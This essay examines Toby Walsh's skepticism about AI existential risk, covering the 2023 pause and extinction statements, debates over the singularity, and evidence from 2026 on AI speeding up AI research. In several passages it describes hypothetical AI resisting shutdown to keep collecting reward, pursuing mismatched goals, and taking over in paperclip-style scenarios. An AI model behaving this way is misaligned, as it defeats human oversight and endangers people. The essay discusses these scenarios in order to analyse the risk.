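# Toby Walsh's skepticism about AI existential risk and the 2023 extinction statements

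## The two statements of 2023 and Walsh's response to them

Toby Walsh is a British computer scientist, professor of artificial intelligence at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales) and chief scientist of its AI institute. His research covers constraint programming, which looks for solutions that satisfy a set of conditions; the related problem of determining whether a logical formula can be true; and social choice, the theory of how groups turn many preferences into one decision. Most people outside the field know him from popular books such as *2062*, *Machines Behaving Badly* and *Faking It*, and from his argument, made since at least 2017, that people worry too much about superintelligent machines and too little about the AI already in use. He does not think AI is safe to leave alone, and in February 2026 he told Australia's National Press Club that the country was dangerously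 unprepared for both the benefits and the harms of the technology, according to UNSW's *Dangerously unprepared* (2026).

Walsh had also campaigned through open letters before 2023. In 2015 he helped release one calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. More than 20,000 people signed it. In 2017 he organized two more, one from over a hundred founders of AI and robotics companies and one to the Australian prime minister. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosted the 2015 letter. It also published the first of the two 2023 statements that made extinction by AI a mainstream subject. If Walsh did not sign that statement, neither a dislike of petitions nor a lack of ties to the institute explains why.

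Superintelligence means an AI more capable than humans in all or nearly all domains. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human dies. If machines took permanent control of the world and kept people alive without any say in it, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

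### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The first statement was the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model and about a week old, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write common safety rules for advanced AI, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The signatories also asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, tracking of very large computing clusters, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, and legal liability for harm.

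The letter's reasons are mixed. Its first two questions are whether machines should flood the public's information with propaganda and whether we should automate away all the jobs. Both concern harms that AI in use today causes or makes easier, or at least harms that grow out of them. The next two are whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace us and whether to risk losing control of civilization. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter.

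According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and most signatories saw it only when they were asked to sign. On the same page, the institute tried to limit the pause to training runs beyond GPT-4's scale, with the amount of computation as a plausible measure. Other research, and products already on the market, would continue. Russell, who signed the letter, said in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that he thought many people had mistaken it for a ban on AI research.

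The press singled out Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the signatories. InnovationAus' *Aussie academics join push to pause AI training beyond GPT-4* reported 1,125 signatures in the first days. The total later reached 31,810.

The one-sentence extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organizers explained that they kept it short because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would let them do so and show how many shared that concern.

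More than 350 people had signed when Goudarzi (2023) reported the release in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gave the most prominence to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Turing Award winners whose work underlies modern neural networks, and to the chief executives of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, but no leader from Meta did.

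The pause letter asked specific companies to take a specific step immediately, while the extinction statement ranks a danger without proposing a remedy, giving a date or probability, or demanding anything of anyone. This helps explain how the heads of the labs that the pause would have stopped could sign it. Not everyone who signed the pause letter fully agreed with it. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at UC Irvine, signed it on the first day although he doubted that a real pause was feasible, Shani Murray reported for the university. He later signed the extinction statement too.

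### The signatories' case

The staff of the Future of Life Institute knew of no law of nature that would keep machines below human-level intelligence, and they pointed out that several companies had made human-level AI or better their stated goal. They conceded that they might be wrong, but argued that if they were right, the consequences were too large to leave to the companies.

The next step in the argument is about goals. Mary-Anne Williams, who holds a chair in innovation at UNSW and signed the extinction statement, set it out in an October 2025 essay that Asia Times republished: "The issue is not malice but mismatch." A designer gives a system an objective, and the system pursues it with more skill than any human could, ignoring whatever the designer forgot to mention. A system told to end climate change may calculate that the efficient course is to remove the species that emits the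 greenhouse gases. Her examples are thought experiments, which show how a disaster could happen but not that it will. They are persuasive because the mistake is so ordinary. People give incomplete instructions all the time, and get away with it because whoever carries them out shares most of their assumptions.

A mismatch would matter less if people could notice it and switch the machine off, but the signatories think a system that learns to collect as much reward as possible would have a reason to prevent this, since it collects none once it is off. That reason exists whatever the system's task and requires no instinct for survival. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* described this fear in May 2023 alongside Hinton's main longer-term worry, that AI systems would write and run their own code and so begin to act autonomously. According to the pause letter,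 not even the creators of the new systems can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them, and engineers who cannot see what a system is aiming at will be slow to notice that it needs correcting.

The last claim is that the loss could not be undone. Extinction is irreversible by definition, which sets this case apart from most arguments about technology. Societies have generally learned to manage dangerous inventions by having accidents and then writing rules, which is impossible if no one survives. Williams makes a milder version of the point with the comparison to the cane toad, which Australia imported to fight pests and has never managed to get rid of. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, its director, Dan Hendrycks, noted that pandemics were not on the public's mind before COVID-19 and concluded that the institutions for AI should exist before an emergency does.

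Even a modest chance of an irreversible outcome is enough to put AI on a list with nuclear war, so people who disagreed widely about the odds of extinction could sign the same sentence. To reject it, a critic has to show that the chance is negligible or that treating the risk as a priority does more harm than good, and Walsh has argued both.

### What Walsh signed and said

The two early lists of Australian signatories to the pause letter do not include Walsh. InnovationAus printed sixteen names from universities and government agencies, none from UNSW. But Startup Daily also named Robert Brooks, a UNSW professor, so at least one of the lists was incomplete. More than 30,000 signatures came in afterwards, and the institute admitted that people had maliciously added false names in the first days. The lists are fair evidence that Walsh was not among the first to sign, but only weak evidence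 about whether he signed later.

The record for the extinction statement is more reliable, because the Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact. Walsh is not among the first several hundred names on its list, which include a number of Australians, such as Williams, then director of UNSW's Business AI Lab, and Peter Christen of the Australian National University, who had also signed the pause letter. The list continues beyond those names and stayed open to new signatories, so this does not prove that Walsh never signed. But a professor of AI with his public profile would probably have been listed near the top, so he most likely signed neither document.

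No direct comment by Walsh on either statement has turned up. By contrast, Yann LeCun, another skeptic and then Meta's chief AI scientist, declined to sign the pause letter and said on Twitter that he disagreed with its premise. Walsh may well have said something similar in one of his many press interviews or in *Faking It*, published in October 2023. Around the same time, he discussed AI as a possible existential threat on a podcast with the Australian writer Stilgherrian, but the show notes list only the topic, not his view. The absence of his signature does not show that he shared LeCun's objection or anyone else's.

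His fullest statement of that spring is a talk at the Sydney Writers' Festival, published by the UNSW Centre for Ideas as *Toby Walsh on the Artificial in Artificial Intelligence*. The events he mentions, such as a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon "just yesterday", place the talk in late May 2023, a few days before the extinction statement. He did not mention the pause letter, which was already two months old.

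Walsh did answer Hinton, who had announced at the start of May that he was leaving Google. Hinton left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, as Brown recounts in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Walsh introduced him to the festival audience as a colleague who was worried about superintelligence, and agreed with him on a good deal. He thought machines would match the full breadth of human abilities "certainly before the end of the century, maybe much quicker than that", and saw every reason to expect them to be smarter than us. Unlike Hinton, he called this a cause for celebration, partly because he thinks clever people overrate what intelligence can do. He said the trouble in 2023 was closer to the opposite, that "we're giving responsibilities to machines that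 are not intelligent enough."

Walsh spent most of the talk on present harms. He described how someone could train a chatbot on Donald Trump's speeches, add a clone of his voice and phone every voter in the United States. He showed an image generator that produced only men when asked for a chief executive on the phone, and said that its makers knew simple ways to fix this but had not bothered. He wondered whether people would one day look back on the scraping of books, pictures and code to train these systems as "the greatest heist in history". He advised his listeners to treat anything they had not seen in person as possibly fake.

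Walsh's views partly overlapped with the pause letter. He shared its alarm about propaganda, and he told graphic designers to think about retraining. The letter's request for watermarks resembled his 2016 proposal for a "Turing red flag" law, which would require any AI system to identify itself as a machine. He did not share the fear behind the letter's last two questions, which is also the sole subject of the extinction statement.

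Walsh came closest to the signatories' position in the talk when he compared AI to an octopus, an animal that is clever in a way quite unlike ours, and said he would not put either in charge of a machine gun. This warning about giving power to a mind that sees the world differently is close to Williams's mismatch, but Walsh was talking about the military and the limited AI systems of the day.

The pause letter's first paragraph includes a claim that advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth and should be planned for accordingly. This comes from a sentence in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a set of 23 guidelines from a conference in California, which Walsh signed. His closest comment on the letter's wording is about that sentence, and he made it six years before the letter was written. When Conn (2017) asked him about it in *Toby Walsh Interview*,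 he agreed with it but played it down, replying that the same could be said of any technology that changes society, and gave the steam engine, social media and fire as examples.

Walsh also signed principle 21, which requires planning against risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". The principle only requires effort in proportion to the expected impact, so someone who expects the impact to be small can consistently sign it, and Walsh's signature need not be read as a concession that he later withdrew. He had reservations about the document anyway, because he thought it contained too many principles, several of them true of science in general.

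He took the problem of goals seriously in that interview. He called value alignment, the task of making a machine's goals and behavior match what people care about, "a problem for stupid AI systems that we build today". His example was a program that advised American courts on sentencing and discriminated against Black defendants. He told Conn that superintelligent systems would amplify such problems, and that he hoped solutions found on simple systems would carry over to them. A signatory of the extinction statement could accept nearly all of that, but whether the solutions will carry over is in dispute.

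On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute followed with a stronger demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Williams signed, as did people with little else in common, such as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. By 2026 the statement had more than 134,000 signatures, but it is unclear whether Walsh's is among them.

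## Whether machine intelligence will run away from us, and when

A person can sign the extinction statement without believing in a sudden runaway, since a machine that took fifty years to overtake us could still be dangerous. But a runaway would leave the least time to notice and correct a mistake, and Walsh wrote a paper arguing that it is unlikely.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, described how machine intelligence could run away from us. A machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than we can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. That machine could design a better one still, and people would soon fall far behind. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and thought that the first such machine would be the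 last invention humanity need ever make. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil later popularized the idea as the singularity.

Good's argument gives a reason for improvement to continue, but not for each step to be large or quick. Most of Walsh's objections concern the size and speed of these steps. Walsh (2016) first presented them at a workshop in Phoenix, and *AI Magazine* printed a nearly identical version of the paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, in 2017. He defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to be more intelligent, and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially and soon exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He expected machines to become smarter than people within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only the runaway growth.

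Walsh starts with two quibbles about the mathematics. First, many proponents of a singularity claim only exponential growth, such as 2 to the power *t*, which never reaches infinity in a finite time. A true singularity needs a function like 1/(1 − *t*), which grows beyond any limit as *t* approaches 1. Second, exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence, so whether progress looks explosive depends partly on the choice of scale. He then assumes that some reasonable scale exists.

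### Walsh's six arguments and Yampolskiy's replies

With Walsh's encouragement, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He disagrees with Walsh less than the title suggests. He had made almost the same six points in 2015, and he too thinks the singularity may never happen, though he considers it more likely than Walsh does.

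**The fast-thinking dog.** Computers run much faster than brains, and some proponents expect this speed to make machines more intelligent than us. Walsh replies that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. In people, at least, intelligence also takes years of experience and training. Yampolskiy objects that nobody has run the experiment. People have taught animals to use signs and do some basic arithmetic, and a dog with thousands of years to practice might learn to play chess decently. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that better mental representations could improve the quality of a machine's thinking as well as its speed. Walsh is probably right about dogs, but much depends on what is being sped up. A machine that already matched a good AI researcher and ran ten times faster would do ten years of reading and programming in one, even if its experiments took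 as long as before.

In his anthropocentric argument, Walsh objects that many accounts of the singularity treat human intelligence as a tipping point. He sees it as part of a spectrum running from cockroaches through mice to humans, and asks whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the smartest person ever. He allows that there may be a tipping point, but sees no reason for it to be at our level. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that an idealized computer can calculate anything that a person with unlimited time and paper can. This would make human intelligence equivalent to a universal computer, which is a special kind of machine. But a cheap laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, and has not set off a singularity. A more relevant threshold is the ability to do AI research without people, and Walsh gives no reason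 to think that machines cannot reach it.

**Meta-intelligence.** Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it, and counts this among his strongest arguments. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision by 2017, mostly through more data and larger networks, but a network that recognized speech better was no better at inventing learning algorithms, which people had to do. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligent machine is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, so it will improve its successors if improvement is possible. That follows from the definition, but does not show that anyone can build such a machine or that large improvements remain to be found. Yampolskiy concedes as much, and calls this "probably the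 strongest of all presented objections".

**Diminishing returns.** AI systems have often improved quickly at first and then slowed down once researchers had made the easiest improvements. Walsh points out that a machine could improve itself forever and still never pass a fixed level. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, he says, the machine would never more than double its intelligence. His example needs a small correction because the limit depends on the size of the first gain. If the first gain is *g*, the total gain is *g* + *g*/2 + *g*/4 and so on, which approaches 2*g*. The machine's intelligence therefore approaches double its starting level only if *g* is half of that level.

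Yampolskiy replies that diminishing gains can still add up without limit. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually exceeds any number. The table compares these patterns with growth by a fixed percentage, for a machine that starts at 100 and gains 10 in its first generation.

| Generations | Each gain is half the last | Gains follow the harmonic series | Each gain is 10% of the current level |
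|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 115 | 121 |
| 10 | just under 120 | 129 | 259 |
| 100 | just under 120 | 152 | about 1.4 million |

The harmonic machine has no ceiling, as Yampolskiy says, but it needs 12,367 generations to double its starting level, and every later doubling takes far longer. This growth is too slow to be called an explosion. If all generations take the same time, exponential growth requires each one to add at least a fixed percentage. Good's argument needs this assumption but does not include it. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yampolskiy cites, made it explicit as the proportionality thesis, under which an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation.

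The time that each generation takes matters just as much. If every 10% gain takes 10% longer than the last, the machine improves at a constant rate. If every gain takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many generations fit into ten times the length of the first, and growth has a mathematical singularity. Walsh borrows a reason to expect delays from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen: the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need for the next step. Yampolskiy thinks that a system's discoveries might instead become more valuable as it improves. Neither had data to settle the question.

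**Limits of intelligence.** No machine can send signals faster than light, and intelligence may have undiscovered limits of its own. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to such limits, but little reason to think that the limits are far above us. Yampolskiy replies that they may be too distant to matter in practice. He also suggests that physical constants might change over time, which does not help his case. Walsh's argument establishes that growth in intelligence must stop somewhere. But a limit a thousand times above human intelligence would still allow everything that the signatories fear, and Walsh does not show that the limit is lower.

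**Computational complexity.** Some problems become harder so quickly that faster machines hardly help. Suppose a method needs 2 to the power *n* steps for a problem of size *n*. A computer that doubles in speed every year can handle a problem only one unit larger each year. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however fast it runs. Yampolskiy agrees, but notes that a superintelligent machine does not have to solve the unsolvable, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Walsh admits that much of AI consists of shortcuts that work well in practice on problems that are intractable in the worst case. These limits also apply to people, so they don't protect people from a machine that is better at everything else.

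Only two of the arguments, meta-intelligence and diminishing returns, describe something that could prevent a runaway. Both depend on facts about AI research that were hard to measure in 2017.

### From 2062 to 2042

Walsh has also tried to establish when machines will match us, which is a separate question. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes his survey of 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists, and 548 readers of an article in The Conversation, a website for academic writing, between 20 January and 5 February 2017. He asked when they expected a computer to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. The table gives the median answers.

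| Chance that it has happened | AI experts | Robotics experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had put the 50% date at 2040, but 72 of their 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. Walsh suspected that people in that specialty were inclined to expect early success. His results fit that suspicion, since Müller and Bostrom's respondents answered much like his non-experts. He concluded that society might have more time to adapt than people feared, and that public expectations needed dampening. His 2018 book *2062* is named for a date one year after his AI experts' median.

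By February 2025, others' predicted dates had moved much earlier. Walsh (2025) listed several predictions in *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity*. Elon Musk expected machines to outsmart us in 2025 or 2026, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in 2026 or 2027. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, named 2028, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, 2029. Yann LeCun thought it would take years, if not decades. Gary Marcus, another prominent skeptic, said it might take 10 years or 100. Walsh mentioned his own prediction of 2062 without changing it, although he also welcomed the "imminent arrival" of smarter AI.

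In Big Issue's *Will AI be the end of humanity?*, Walsh wrote that given recent progress he "might update the title" of his book "today to 2042". The article has no date, but he describes LeCun as having led AI at Meta "until recently", so he wrote it at the end of 2025 or in 2026. The new date is twenty years earlier than the one in the book's title, and 4 to 14 years earlier than the 2046 to 2056 that his singularity paper implied in 2016. It is also much closer to the non-experts' 2039 than to the experts' 2061, so the public, whose expectations he had wanted to dampen, may have had the better estimate.

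Walsh's date is still at least 13 years later than those of the four executives. They have commercial reasons to sound confident, and confident predictions have failed before. In 1993 Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. The two years Musk gave are nearly over as well. But Walsh could choose any earlier date without abandoning his paper's argument, because in it he accepts that machines will overtake us and disputes only what happens next.

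### The pace of progress in late 2026

In his 2017 survey paper, Walsh named common-sense reasoning and understanding ordinary language as fundamental difficulties for AI. By late 2026, an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, guesses that the model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or a closely related model. This result makes 2062 look very late for machines to surpass people at mathematics.

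AI progress is much more uneven on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people and measures the longest ones a model can complete. In METR's tests, that length has grown exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the results with longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to test is part of AI research, so the models' weakness at designing tests bears on whether machine intelligence will run away from us.

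OpenAI's own data show that its models suddenly began to improve faster at predicting text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The scores are for base models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

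Walsh's quibble about scales applies here, because a straight line in the logarithm means a constant percentage fall in perplexity, and neither scale measures intelligence. Nine months of data are also too few to distinguish one bend between two straight lines from a curve that keeps getting steeper. gw's ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise finds little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI's progress came mainly from later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure. Kaplan (2026) also notes this omission in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the article that made Anthropic's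 own curve public. Broader indexes of capability do not show the same bend, and METR's researchers have only a tentative explanation for the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

METR looked directly for evidence that machines are improving machines, which better text prediction does not by itself show. A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026, and Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The uncertainty is large. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis,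 and the estimate drops to 1.4 when the team includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Even the low estimates count against the meta-intelligence argument. Walsh wrote in 2017 that every improvement to deep learning had come from human intelligence, and that we might have to program much of superhuman AI "painfully ourselves". If METR is roughly right, AI now does a good part of that work. His distinction between doing a task and getting better at it is still valid, but it no longer gives us much reason to expect machines to be bad at AI research.

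The diminishing-returns argument has held up better. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much AI must be helping if progress has doubled. Computing power was growing no faster than before, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to account for the whole speed-up. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labor, so labor would have to increase four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Needing ten times the labor for twice the progress means that returns diminish steeply, and AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace.

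Cotra nevertheless thinks the process could compound, because better models will give more help, and her naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration. This is evidence against Allen's brake taking effect soon, though the next problems may be harder than the last.

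The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that the acceleration is compounding. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI research were compounding, one might expect the same lab to speed up repeatedly, but each had sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training method later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found an acceleration on three of four measures and also attributed it to reasoning models. METR's team had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so its judgment that AI assistance is the main cause deserves some weight. But a single doubling fits both the early stages of a runaway and a one-time jump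 to a faster, steady pace. A second doubling at Anthropic, without faster growth in computing power or another new training method, would be much harder to reconcile with Walsh's paper.

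## Whether a more intelligent machine could or would destroy humanity

Machines far more intelligent than people would still be harmless if they cared about us or had no way to hurt us, and Walsh has argued for both. In his February 2025 essay for The Conversation, he gave three reasons why superintelligence does not greatly concern him, and in September 2026 he ranked five ways AI might kill everyone.

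### Hinton's argument and the babies

Walsh's February essay is partly an answer to Geoffrey Hinton, who in December 2024 put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Hinton's estimates vary a good deal; *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying in April 2024 that the risk was above 50%. His argument, which has changed less, is that a machine much smarter than us would be very good at manipulation, because it would have learned that from us, and that a less intelligent thing rarely controls a more intelligent one.

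Walsh offers two counterexamples: babies control their parents, and American presidents are not smarter than all their citizens. Neither carries over easily to machines. A baby gets its way because parents evolved to care what happens to it, and nobody yet knows how to make a machine care about people as reliably. A president governs smarter citizens through officials, courts and an army, all staffed by people about as smart as those citizens. The two examples also don't refute Hinton, who had said only that such cases are very few. Walsh concedes that "in broad terms, Hinton has a point", because intelligence put humans in charge of the planet, and apes and ants now depend on our goodwill.

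### Wisdom, institutions and competition

Walsh's first reason for calm is that intelligence brings wisdom and humility, since the smartest person is the one who knows how little they know. The standard reply is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at working out how to reach a goal, and a machine can gain that skill without changing the goal. Making a chess program stronger, for example, does not change its goal of winning. A clever enough machine might discover moral truths, if there are any, but it would also have to care about them, since a con man can understand trust very well and still exploit it. Humility is no safeguard either, because a machine that knew the limits of its knowledge would check a harmful plan as carefully as a kind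 one.

Walsh's own essay counts against him on whether intelligence brings wisdom. He says that attempts to program machines with ethical values often fail, which would hardly matter if wisdom came with intelligence. He also explains Hinton's warnings by saying that intelligent people "assign a little too much importance to intelligence", but if intelligence brought wisdom, those warnings would deserve extra weight.

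But Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. It removes Walsh's guarantee without showing that the machines companies build will have bad goals. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to behave well, so their goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, go much further. They think a superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build one with today's methods. That claim needs evidence about how training shapes goals, which the orthogonality thesis cannot provide.

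The second reason is that superintelligence already exists, as institutions. No single person knows how to build a nuclear power station, but people collectively do, and this has not ended human affairs. Walsh makes the same argument in his 2026 book, *God AI*, using the example of Apple, which can make an iPhone even though no human can make one from scratch.

This comparison is good as far as competence goes, but a company consists of people and depends on them at every level. Its employees need food and clean air, they can refuse orders or talk to journalists, and if the company killed its customers it would have no income. This dependence limits what even a badly run institution can do to humanity, but it would not limit machines that could run their own power plants and factories. No such machines exist yet, so Walsh's comparison fits today's AI fairly well, but it fails for the systems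 the signatories fear.

One expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks humans could lose power gradually as well as in a sudden takeover. Governments and companies could hand one job after another to AI until they no longer needed workers, soldiers or taxpayers. They would then have less reason to keep those people fed and content.

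Walsh's third reason is the best of the three. He says that competition keeps collective intelligence in check, provided that governments set rules for the market, and gives the rivalry between Apple and Samsung as an example. Several AIs of similar ability could restrain one another in the same way. If one tried to take over a country's power grid, the others might notice and have their own reasons to stop it, which makes a takeover by a single machine less likely. This protection would disappear if one system became far more capable than the rest.

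Competition between AIs might also fail to benefit humans. The rivalry between Apple and Samsung benefits customers because they can take their money elsewhere, but AIs might compete for land, electricity and computing power instead. In the late nineteenth century the European powers competed fiercely for territory in Africa, and this did not benefit the people who lived there. Competition can also make AI developers careless. Walsh accepts this, and calls the incentives to win the "AI race" and ignore the risks worrying.

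### The condition about agency

Walsh introduces the three reasons with the words "Putting agency aside". By agency he means an ability to act in the world, and he thinks it would be very irresponsible to give AI agency over critical infrastructure or let it synthesize potentially harmful DNA. The Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the extinction statement, agrees with him about infrastructure. Its *AI Risk* advises against letting AI systems oversee critical infrastructure, or pursue open-ended goals on their own, unless someone has proved them safe.

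In February 2025 Walsh found it "especially troubling" that companies like OpenAI were giving AI agency, then mostly in products that answered emails or helped new employees settle in. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that the leading systems had made enormous leaps in autonomy and hacking ability within a year. Walsh's three reasons apply to machines without much agency, unlike the ones companies are building.

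Walsh takes some comfort from existing safeguards. Australia requires the operators of critical infrastructure to reduce serious risks as far as is practicable, and there are checks to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA by mail. "Artificial intelligence doesn't change this," he writes, and AI's risks are "not new risks". The kinds of harm are not new, but the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) points out that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of old risks and how they interact. A check that catches an occasional amateur may not be enough against thousands of capable attempts.

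### Five ways to kill everyone

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior member of Anthropic's staff, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI ‘could kill us all’* (2026) reports that Hubinger considered the current risk low but worried about systems that could improve themselves.

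Walsh responded with an essay, which the Australian Human Rights Institute also published on a UNSW site as *How would AI actually kill all humans?* He ordered five scenarios from vaguest to most precise, and argued that this is also roughly their order from least to most probable.

The first scenario is that a superintelligence kills us in a way we cannot foresee. Walsh finds this annoying because nobody can argue with it, since we would have to be superintelligent to know what such a machine could do, just as a dog cannot imagine thermonuclear war. His complaint is fair, because nobody can give evidence for a threat that nobody can describe. But this doesn't make the threat improbable, any more than the dog's failure to imagine nuclear war makes the war less likely. "Some way we have not thought of" covers every method missing from the list, and adding detail to a story can only lower its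 probability. Walsh also reassures readers that superintelligence may still be some distance away.

The second example is Bostrom's paperclip machine. Its makers tell it to produce as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all available matter into paperclips, including people, whose bodies contain useful atoms. This is an extreme case of the mismatched goals Williams warned about. When he describes the example, Walsh doesn't dispute that a superintelligence could have such a goal, which is hard to reconcile with his view in 2025 that intelligence brings wisdom. In 2026 he objects that the story "confuses intelligence with power". He argues that paperclip factories need planning permission, and that the public would object, interest groups would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers.

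Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarizes Walsh's reasoning on the third and fourth scenarios, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war. He takes the pandemic more seriously than the paperclip scenario, partly because researchers at Stanford have used an AI model to design new viruses. But he expects biology to limit the damage, because viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, and those that kill quickly have less time to spread. COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity, and modern medicine and sanitation would make even the Black Death far less destructive today. However, this trade-off is a tendency among natural diseases, and someone designing a virus might be able to get around it.

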